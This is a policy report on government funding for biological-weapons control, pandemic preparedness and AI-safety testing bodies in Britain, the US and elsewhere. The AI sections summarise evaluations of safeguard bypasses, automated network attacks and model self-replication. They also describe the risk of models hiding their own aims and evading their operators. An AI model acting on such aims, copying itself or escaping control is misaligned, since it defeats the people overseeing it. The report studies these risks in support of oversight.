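An average McDonald's in the United States now takes in about $4 million a year, so the convention's budget is probably still smaller, as Ord said, but the gap has narrowed. The convention's costs have grown mainly because of inflation and longer negotiations. A Review Conference costs extra. The total in the United Nations' *Estimated costs of the Preparatory Committee and Seventh Review Conference* (2010) was $2.01 million.

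The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a useful comparison for the biological convention, will spend €82.9 million in 2026, or about $96 million (OPCW, 2025). That is about thirty times the estimate for the biological convention. The OPCW will spend €33.2 million of it on verification and plans 210 inspections of civilian chemical sites. The $80 million a year that Ord proposed would bring the biological convention close to the OPCW's budget.

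Members have not always paid even the small sum they owe. By 2017 the UN convened meetings and renewed staff contracts only when the cash was already in hand and members had cleared old debts, according to *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench. That April the unit's staff got contracts only to the end of the year, and there wasn't enough money for the December meeting, according to The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)*. Five states owed more than three-quarters of the debt in 2018, and delegates held one day of that year's meeting without interpreters, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2018 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties* (2018). The meeting set up a reserve fund, filled by voluntary contributions, to cover late payments. The BioWeapons Prevention Project reported that finances had improved by 2023,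 partly because more members paid on time.

Some governments also fund particular projects. Canada has committed $4.5 million (presumably Canadian dollars) between March 2026 and March 2029 to promote the treaty in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific (Government of Canada, *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, 2026). That is around US$1 million a year, equivalent to perhaps a third of the convention's own budget. Foundations pay none of the core budget.

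### The talks in late 2026

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention and urged it to finish by the end of 2025, but it missed that date. By the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group is further from success than this makes it sound, because it works by consensus. One objection can block the report, and if the report fails, the agreement on each paragraph lapses.

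The remaining disputes are old. Countries that import biological equipment want to be able to challenge refusals to sell it to them, while exporters want to keep full control over what they sell and to whom. American delegates raised questions about making verification legally binding. Russia and Iran objected to parts of the text in earlier sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on a body to review new science, but also doubts about whether the group can finish on time.

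The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the rest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Even complete success would not change that soon, because the draft would create the scientific body and another to promote cooperation but would only start further talks on verification. The Review Conference in 2027 would then have to act on it.

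The unit would need more staff to support the two new bodies. In December 2025, delegates left the number undecided because they had not settled the unit's new tasks, the BioWeapons Prevention Project reported.

### Bodies that raised more

Governments have given far more to international bodies that work on vaccines and outbreaks. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccines that have little commercial market. Norway, India, the Gates Foundation, the British medical charity Wellcome and the World Economic Forum launched it in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed that promising vaccines could sit untested for years. One of CEPI's early grants went to an Oxford University vaccine against MERS, a coronavirus disease. The Oxford team later used the same method for its COVID-19 vaccine.

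The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, began in 2022. It gives poorer countries grants for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers. The World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had estimated that these countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad.

| Appeal | Sought | Pledged | Share from foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPI, first five years | $1 billion | $460 million at launch | about 43% |
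| CEPI, 2022–2026 | $3.5 billion | about $1.5 billion at a 2022 summit | about 20% |
| Pandemic Fund, 2022 | part of $10.5 billion a year | about $1.4 billion at launch | about 3% |

Foundations mattered most when CEPI began, with Gates and Wellcome each pledging $100 million. Their share of the funding fell as governments joined, which the optimists' forecast implies. But COVID-19 had arrived in the meantime, so governments may have been responding to the pandemic more than to the foundations' example.

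Pledges to the Pandemic Fund later rose to around $2 billion, and in 2024 the fund asked for another $2 billion. By October, donors had promised nearly half of the new amount. The largest pledge, up to $667 million from the Biden administration, still depended on Congress. By the end of 2024 the fund had awarded $885 million in grants, less than a tenth of one year's estimated need. Countries receive this money in stages as their projects proceed, so a grant is not paid in full when it is awarded.

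The WHO has a much larger budget, but only part of it is for epidemics. In 2022 and 2023 the United States provided about 15 per cent of the WHO's income and the Gates Foundation about 10 per cent. President Trump gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025, and the United States left a year later owing about $260 million in dues. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

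The American withdrawal was a rare natural test of free riding, because the largest contributor left while everyone else could still enjoy the benefits. The remaining members approved a 20 per cent rise in membership dues in May 2025, and China promised an extra $500 million over five years. Members trying only to keep their own costs down would have resisted paying more. However, the new money replaced only part of the American contribution.

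That same month, the remaining members adopted a pandemic agreement. It contains little about who should pay for preparation, and it depends on an exchange in which countries quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and manufacturers that use them set aside some of their vaccines and drugs for the WHO to distribute. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have settled the details of this exchange, which they were still negotiating in September 2026, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). Poorer countries fear that they will hand over samples and then wait for vaccines, as they did for COVID-19, while richer ones worry about burdening their drug companies.

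### Free riding or refusal

Free riding fits the record of CEPI and the Pandemic Fund quite well. Few governments objected to their work and both were ready to spend more, but donors gave less than half the amount requested in most of the appeals.

It is a poor explanation for the biological convention's budget, partly because the sums are too small. The American share of $3 million is about $700,000, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the health department spends each year on medical countermeasures. Even if the United States paid the whole $80 million a year, it would need only a tiny cut in risk to break even. The poorest members would each pay about $800 a year toward an $80 million budget.

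Free riding also cannot explain why nearly the same countries pay thirty times as much to police chemical weapons as they pay for the Biological Weapons Convention. Eliminating chemical weapons is a global public good too, and 32 members of the chemical inspectorate are in arrears. It has inspectors because its members agreed to verification before the treaty came into force, and that agreement led to the funding.

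At the August 2026 talks, delegates discussed a trust fund for cooperation and assistance, which would rely on voluntary donations. The United States objected to letting the fund take money from donors other than member states, such as the European Union, although every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. The United States did not make its reasons clear, but saving money is very unlikely to have been one of them, because a government trying to free ride would welcome other donors.

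Russia has obstructed the convention more openly. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, its objections to the rules of procedure have kept annual meetings from properly discussing the budget or the unit's work since 2022. The 2025 meeting was supposed to last three days. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that it closed on the first day, after delegates from 119 member states failed to agree on a programme of work or the rules. CEPI does not have this problem, because a few willing governments could start it without the others' agreement.

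Inattention may explain some of the neglect. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN's digital library and found that 67 of 97 mentions of existential risk concerned nuclear war. But governments that send delegates to Geneva for 18 days a year know about the Biological Weapons Convention, and several of them don't want what a larger budget would pay for.

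Some of their reasons have merit. A biological arsenal can start from a single vial, whereas a chemical one consists of tonnes of material that inspectors can count and watch being destroyed. A vaccine plant can be used to make a weapon and its tanks cleaned before inspectors arrive. Inspections that can't reliably find a hidden programme might also give false reassurance, as American officials argued in 2001. Supporters of inspections answer that a cheat would have to hide more and take more risks, and that rules on what inspectors may see can protect trade secrets, as they do in the chemical industry.

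American policy has also changed with the administration. In December 2024 the Biden administration suggested a lean new organisation that would cost about half as much as the chemical weapons inspectorate, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *End of the first week* (2024). Its staff would make compulsory "familiarization visits" to biodefence sites and the most secure laboratories, which the American delegation suggested could replace routine verification visits. In September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly an AI system to verify compliance with the convention, but in August 2026 his delegates were among those questioning binding commitments. Kazakhstan has also proposed an international agency, which Russia said it could support if the agency answered to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

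The small budget therefore reflects how much authority states will give the convention more than how much they value a world without biological weapons. For the same reason, the gap between $3 million and $80 million is a misleading guide to what extra money would achieve. Another million dollars could pay for more staff, training and help with national laws, but even $80 million would not give the unit the right to enter a laboratory. A treaty can also work without a large staff. The BioWeapons Prevention Project largely credits the convention with keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread, though nobody can say how many states would have built them without it.

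## Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterparts abroad

At the start of 2023, no government had a team that tested the most capable AI models for catastrophic dangers. Britain has since built one with more than 100 technical staff, starting with money that ministers had mostly meant for something else.

### How a taskforce became an institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large AI model, like the one behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks. Ministers took the idea from the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The new body was to build British expertise in the technology and help public services adopt it. Its brief included safety, but safety was not the main reason for the funding.

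Warnings from AI researchers changed the taskforce's purpose within weeks. In March thousands of people had begun signing an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and six days later all three signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

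In June Sunak made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, the taskforce's chair. Hogarth had written in the Financial Times in April that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". Matt Clifford, another investor, helped organise an international summit on the subject. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank with funding from donors worried about existential risk, had been urging officials to prepare for extreme risks from AI. The taskforce's advisory board included Paul Christiano, who ten years earlier had expected governments to become more concerned about safety once powerful AI was visibly coming.

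At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the government promised to keep funding it at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it needed the money.

This is better evidence for Muehlhauser's case for hope than anything in the record on pandemics, because the government acted on AI's rising performance and experts' alarm before AI had caused a disaster. But the £100 million was already available when the experts' warnings reached Downing Street, and a summit gave Britain a leading role in a subject that every large country cared about. Asteroid searches were funded in much the same way, because they fitted in with something else that politicians wanted.

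The institute kept its funding after the change of government in July 2024, although the following month Labour ministers shelved £1.3 billion of planned spending on computing for AI and other research.

### What the change of name altered

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, still credited the AI Safety Institute with giving Britain global leadership on safety. A month later, governments were moving away from the word "safety". The Paris summit that February was called the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Three days after the summit ended, the British science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

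Kyle said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not deal with freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias.

Anyone worried about existential risk could have read this as bad news, because "security" usually means protection against hostile people. That meaning covers misuse, where somebody deliberately uses a model to cause harm, but not loss of control, where the model itself acts against its operators' intentions. A company can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and by watching for suspicious customers, but neither measure helps much if the model has aims of its own and hides them.

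In practice the institute kept both. The AI Security Institute lists cyber misuse and the strength of companies' safeguards among its research areas, and also three that concern loss of control:

- alignment, or how reliably AI systems behave as intended
- control, or how to oversee a system that may be somewhat misaligned
- autonomy, which includes whether a system can copy itself or evade attempts to control it.

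The institute's largest research fund, launched five months after the change of name, is for alignment. The change of name affected work on everyday social harms more than work on extinction risk, and it may have made the latter easier to defend in a government that wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. The international summits changed focus more than the institute did. The next one, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit, although British ministers still used it to announce money for alignment research.

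### The money, year by year

| Financial year (April to March) | Money for the institute |
|---|---|
| From 2023/24 | £100 million to start the taskforce |
| 2025/26 | £66 million |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year, £240 million in all |
| Announced October 2026 | £120 million more |

The yearly figures come from DSIT (2025), the science department's research plans. The institute says it receives £66 million a year, which matches only the first of those years. The £240 million dates from the government's June 2025 Spending Review, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported.

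DSIT described the £60 million a year as enough to maintain current operations. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the budget for 2029/30 would buy about 16 per cent less than the one for 2025/26. So in October 2025 Britain was planning for a slow decline in its capacity to test AI, during years when the models were widely expected to become much more powerful.

A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promised the institute an additional £120 million. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), a report for the newspaper City AM, lists the same £120 million in the final Budget package four days later. Neither says how many years the money covers, and the annual budget depends heavily on this. Spread over the four years of the existing plan, the money adds £30 million a year and raises the total to £90 million a year. If it starts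 in April 2027 and runs to the end of that plan, the institute gets £100 million a year. Over two years, the institute would get £120 million a year, twice what DSIT had planned.

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers studying how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The fund had £15 million when the institute announced it in July 2025. By February 2026 it had over £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, and Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several charities are also backers. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries. Since some of the £27 million was for a second round, the average first-round grant was below £450,000. A good part of the fund is private money, so the whole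 fund shouldn't be counted as government spending. A later section discusses how company money affects the institute's independence.

The institute's £60 million a year, about $80 million, is twice what Shulman and Thornley's benchmark implies for Britain. Their benchmark for the United States was $1 billion a year on AI safety and governance. Britain gets about a twenty-fifth of the American benefit from the same programme, so a proportionate benchmark would be $40 million. To break even on British lives alone, the institute would have to lower the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 32,000, which is one part in 340 of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies. On Fodor's much lower estimate, it would have to remove about three-fifths of the risk, which no testing body could plausibly do.

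By this measure Britain doesn't underfund AI safety, which counts against the pessimists. The measure is weak, though, because the $1 billion was a rough guess. The British budget is about 0.002 per cent of GDP, which is tiny compared with the whole percentages of national income that the economic models set aside for AI safety. The companies have also grown much faster than the institute. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) notes that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion of operating expenses last year, roughly 150 times the institute's annual budget. Leigh's warning that safety budgets can rise while the danger rises faster applies more clearly here than to asteroids or disease.

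### The October 2026 package

The extra £120 million was part of a larger set of measures. The Treasury announced most of them on 24 October, and the chancellor, John Healey, added a National Agentic Security Unit on Budget day. The table leaves out about £200 million for things like investment in British AI firms, chip design and research on jobs.

| Measure | Amount | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
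| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Misuse and loss of control |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Natural and deliberate outbreaks |
| Disease surveillance, drugs and vaccines | £65 million | Natural and deliberate outbreaks |
| Centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million | Cyberattack |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyberattack |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | AI systems acting outside their intended controls |
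| Cyber security in public services | £24 million | Cyberattack |

These come to £479 million, of which only the £40 million for the new unit, about 8 per cent, is specifically for loss of control. The share would rise to a third if the institute also spent all of its £120 million on that problem, but the institute has to test for misuse as well. The claim that governments put familiar harms first therefore holds up, although a budget line for AI that escapes human control would have seemed strange in 2020.

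The events behind the package were near misses. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects it to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. On 12 October, before the funding pledge, ministers announced work on how to respond to serious incidents with AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They also said they would look at ways of getting companies to report near misses, and would consider loss of control when strengthening a cyber security bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

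Spending followed visible events, as predicted, even though those events had not killed anyone. By contrast, Congress did not fund a long-term pandemic programme after COVID-19. Cost may partly explain the difference, since the whole British package costs only about 1 per cent of the $88.2 billion that Biden requested.

#### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The £100 million laboratory and the £65 million for surveillance and medicines make up a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the laboratory will be an independent non-profit organisation whose first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. So it will mainly use AI against disease, whatever the source. Its research is also meant to cover threats that AI makes possible, but stopping a model from helping someone design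 a pathogen is more the responsibility of the institute and the companies.

Work of this kind would help against an unfamiliar engineered virus as well as a natural one, and American biodefence has tended to neglect such preparation. It also has obvious everyday benefits, which probably made it easier to fund.

The government advertised the laboratory as having up to £300 million behind it, of which £100 million is government money. The other £200 million is from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that they are giving credits and access to models, not cash. OpenAI promises £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic promises up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits let the laboratory use models without paying, but it can't use them to pay salaries or buy sequencing machines.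 The companies also set the value of the credits themselves, so the gift may cost them far less than £200 million. Comparisons with other governments' funding should therefore include only the £100 million from the government.

### What the institute produces

The institute mainly tests new AI models, ideally before the public can use them. A company gives the staff access to a model, sometimes without its usual safeguards, so that they can see everything it can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. Some tests are questions that a computer can mark, and others give the model tools and a goal in a simulated computer system. Specialists also try to write prompts that get around the model's safeguards. The institute sends the results to the company, which can fix the problems found, and to the government. It publishes only some of them.

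In April 2026 the institute published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company had held back from general release because of its hacking skills. In one test, the model attacked a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test shows what the model could do to a weakly protected company, but not what would happen at a bank with a good security team.

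This was mainly a test of misuse, but skill at breaking into networks would also matter if a model were trying to escape its operators. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, addressed that possibility more directly, with results on simplified versions of the tasks a model would need to complete to copy itself onto other computers. The best models' success rate rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. These results measure ability, and a model that can copy itself may have no tendency to do so.

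The same report has the best evidence that the testing makes models safer. The institute's specialists had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a general method of getting biological weapons advice rose from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. The companies did most of the work of strengthening those safeguards, and nobody can say how much of it they would have done without the institute. Still, a company learns more from an outside team that keeps getting past its safeguards than from a report saying such products are dangerous.

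The rest of the institute's output is easier for outsiders to use. It gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. It also houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that governments commissioned at Bletchley and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads.

### Testing by permission

No British law requires a company to give the institute a model, or to wait for the results before releasing it. At Bletchley several leading companies agreed to let governments test their models, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet given the institute access before release. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American testers examine new models before release. But Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release in March 2025, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking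 its promise.

The institute's access to models may also depend on the US government. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". Nearly all the companies that cooperate with the institute are American. If the US government asked them to stop sharing unreleased models with foreigners, the institute's skilled testers would have no new models to test, at least until those models went on sale. Once a model is available for anyone to download, the institute can study it freely, but nobody can recall it.

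In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833. He argued that early factory laws had achieved little until Parliament created inspectors to enforce them. There were only four at first, for thousands of mills, but they had a legal right to enter a mill and could penalise its owner. Britain has not yet passed a law giving the institute similar powers, so when Narayan told companies not to release a system whose risks they couldn't control, he was only making a request.

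Under the voluntary approach, companies show the institute more than a law might require, and its staff can advise on a design while there is still time to change it. That relationship could suffer if the institute became a regulator. But the approach works only with companies that choose to cooperate, and the ones most likely to cause a disaster may not be among them.

### Institutes elsewhere

Other governments set up similar bodies after the Bletchley summit, most of them much smaller. Their budgets are hard to compare because several of the bodies are part of larger research agencies and some of the figures cover several years. A dash in the table marks a body with no widely reported separate budget.

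| Body | Budget | Staff | Powers over AI companies | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year, plus a share of £120 million | over 100 technical | None | 2025–2026 |
| EU AI Office | about €46 million at the start | over 125 | Can demand information, test models and impose fines | 2024–2025 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | — | None | 2024 |
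| Japan AI Safety Institute | — | about 30 | None | 2025 |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | — | about 30 planned | None; a ministry enforces the AI law | 2024 |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50 million for the university centre that hosts it | — | None | 2022 |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | about 205 million rupees ($2.4 million) for safe and trusted AI | — | None | 2024 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | — | — | None; the internet regulator has its own | 2025 |

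Unlike its counterparts, the EU AI Office is a regulator. It enforces the EU's AI Act, and only some of its staff work on the dangers of the most capable models. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also require access to a model. Britain's institute lacks these powers, but it has more experience of testing and a budget at least as large.

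The Chinese association links universities, state laboratories and research institutes that already worked on AI safety, and it represents them abroad. It isn't really a government testing body. China's internet regulator can require a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, but the assessments deal mostly with banned political content. India's institute is also a network and divides its work among universities. Canada's institute funds much of its research through CIFAR, a research charity, and the National Research Council.

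A small budget can be reasonable for a country with no leading AI company, because its institute can't easily get access to unreleased models. The institute can still test how well released models behave in the country's own languages, as Singapore and Japan have done. Funding alone is also a poor measure of how much these bodies could lower the risk. A further €10 million would do little to make the EU AI Office more effective if its officials were unwilling to use their power to fine.

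### Do others free ride on British testing?

Canada's C$50 million comes to about US$7 million a year, less than a tenth of what Britain planned to spend before October 2026. Per person, Britain spends about seven times as much. If British testers find a weakness in an AI model and the company fixes it, Canadians who use the model are safer too, so Canada appears to be free riding.

A more innocent explanation is that it may be efficient for one or two countries to do this work for everybody, as long as the others contribute something else. A dozen governments running the same test on the same model would learn little more than one would, and companies would be less patient with repeated requests. Canada's CIFAR and Australia's AI Safety Institute, for example, both support the Alignment Project. The project pays researchers in eight countries, so Britain is evidently not trying to keep the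 benefits at home.

Britain also gets benefits that other countries don't. It sees some models early, attracts researchers who would otherwise work for the companies, and has more influence over international rules than its AI industry alone would give it. Narayan expects the institute to help shape technical standards, and AI will be a central subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The institute resembles the asteroid missions in bringing its funder such benefits. Nobody has proposed a larger joint programme, so free riding is a less convincing explanation than it would be if other governments had wanted one and then refused to pay their share, as happened with the Pandemic Fund.

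Other governments can gain only a limited amount from British testing. In November 2024 ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, held the first meeting of an international network of institutes. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

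Members of the international network of AI safety institutes mostly share methods. In one joint exercise in 2025, Singapore led tests of whether AI agents leak private information or help with fraud, while Britain led the tests of cyber security. Teams in several countries ran the same tasks in their own languages and compared the results, which depended a good deal on settings and translation. Such comparisons are useful because governments can't agree on what is dangerous if they measure it differently. But the exercises used models that were already available. Results for unreleased models contain trade secrets, and sometimes instructions that a terrorist could use, so Britain has shared that work mainly with the American centre. Other members, such as Kenya and South Korea, benefit if a company fixes a fault that this testing finds, but their governments may never learn about the fault.

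## The United States Center for AI Standards and Innovation

President Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the US AI Safety Institute, the American counterpart of Britain's institute, at the same Bletchley summit. Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit. The institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards and does not regulate companies. Paul Christiano, who had also advised the British taskforce, became its head of AI safety in April 2024. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test new models before and after release.

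In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses. Testing remained voluntary for American companies.

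A month later, the White House assigned the centre many tasks in its AI Action Plan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants the centre to grow, estimated what they would cost.

| Task | Cost, $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Develop tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Follow AI progress at home and abroad, and run the tests | 13.7 |
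| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | 10.2 |
| Management, support staff, computing and contracts | about 32 |
| Total | 84 |

The estimate allows about $350,000 per technical employee, including overheads. A minimal centre would cost $26 million and could run basic tests, but it would have to drop many of the lesser tasks. The plan lists only what agencies "should" do, so they would break no law by leaving the work undone.

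### Why the budget has three sizes

Congress gave the centre $10 million in FY2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the FY2026 law, which sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of that for the centre. Congress therefore set a minimum for NIST's AI research but only a maximum for the centre, which tests the most capable models.

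NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's existing base at $11 million. NIST does not explain the extra million, but it added $947,000 to its AI programme for inflation and similar costs. If all of this went to the centre, a $10 million base would become $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million.

The same $947,000 adjustment probably explains why two sources give different figures for the centre's planned FY2027 funding. The increase requested in the budget submission is $16.053 million, which would bring the centre to $27 million. But *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from two NIST officials, shows funding rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, an increase of $17.0 million. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026), a briefing for a hearing, shows that this increase already includes the adjustment.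 The slides seem to count it twice, once in the $11.0 million and again in the $17.0 million, so $27 million is the better figure.

The third figure, $15 million, is IFP's estimate of what the centre had available to spend in FY2026. The estimate includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies improve their computer systems. The loan covered FY2025 and FY2026. Unless some of it is left over, the centre began FY2027 with a third less money than the year before. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, offered an amendment in June 2026 on repaying loans, but withdrew it.

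An agency may also spend more or less in a year than Congress appropriates. Congress provided $51 million for all of NIST's AI work in FY2025, and NIST committed $38.2 million of it. With money carried over, NIST planned to commit $70 million in FY2026, $14 million more than Congress provided for that year.

### A request, a bill and no new money

The White House's request would nearly triple the centre's appropriation while cutting NIST as a whole from $1.85 billion to $854 million. The budget submission proposes an above-inflation increase for only one NIST programme, AI. Quantum research and biotechnology would each lose about a third of their money. The centre would get 34 new posts, including some for specialists in AI testing and cyberattack. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations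 of frontier models.

NIST justifies the increase by citing America's "technological and marketplace dominance" over foreign competitors. It mentions cyber, chemical and biological threats, but not AI systems that escape human control. Outside groups used similar arguments. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations, including AI safety groups, two universities and a software trade association, wrote to House appropriators asking for more money for NIST and the centre (ARI 2026). They wrote mostly about American leadership and public trust, and named no sum. Competition with China may help AI testing get funding, as NASA's other plans did for asteroid searches.

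Members of Congress have tried to write the centre into law. It exists only because two administrations wanted it, so a future commerce secretary could close it. In 2024 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a bill for a similar body. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* lists it among the bills the House science committee approved, but it did not become law. Obernolte's new bill, H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032 and change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee approved it by 29 votes to none in June 2026.

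The $20 million is something of a placeholder. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called it "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right sum. Lofgren said she would have supported the $100 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured an increase, but worried that the wrong authorization could delay the bill later. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan are also leading a broader draft bill that would write the centre into law, override many state AI laws and add safety provisions for the most capable models.

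The committee added to the centre's duties without extra money to carry them out. According to the House Science Committee's record of the session, members agreed to have the centre study AI systems that do AI research on their own, develop standards for AI agents and support research into how models reach their answers. The first duty is directly relevant to loss of control, since models that improve their successors could become dangerous faster than people could test them.

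| Sum for the centre | What it is | Does it provide money? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | FY2026 appropriation | Yes, up to that amount |
| $27 million | White House request for FY2027 | No |
| $20 million a year | Authorization in H.R. 9363 | No, and the bill is not law |
| $100 million a year | Withdrawn amendment to H.R. 9363 | No |
| $84 million a year | IFP's estimate for the full list of tasks | No |

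Even if Congress passed H.R. 9363, the appropriations committees would still have to provide the $20 million. Another pending bill, H.R. 8516, would explicitly make NIST's duty to set up the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the copy on the website Bill Sponsor.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill in May. The committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, lists $1.3 billion for NIST, including $275 million for projects that individual members chose. NIST's laboratories would get $725 million, slightly less than the White House requested and $118 million less than in FY2026. An increase for the centre would therefore have to come from funding for other laboratory work.

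The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft on 12 November, after what McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, describes as a long delay. The draft would provide $1.1 billion for NIST, according to the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields in which the committee wants to strengthen American research. Neither committee's summary gives a figure for the centre. NIST's total is a poor guide to the centre's funding, because in FY2026 the total rose by 60 per cent while the centre's share stayed at $10 million.

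Neither bill is law. On 19 November, Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported that negotiators had still not settled funding levels, with the stopgap due to expire on 11 December. A stopgap normally continues spending at the previous year's rate and bars new programmes. At $10 million a year, the centre gets about $2 million for the ten weeks the stopgap covers, and its planned expansion has to wait.

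So far, the appropriation has not risen in response to visible events. It stayed at $10 million from FY2024 to FY2026 while the best models improved quickly, which counts against Muehlhauser's case for hope. The White House proposed a large increase, but IFP points out that officials prepared it before the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how well AI could carry out cyberattacks.

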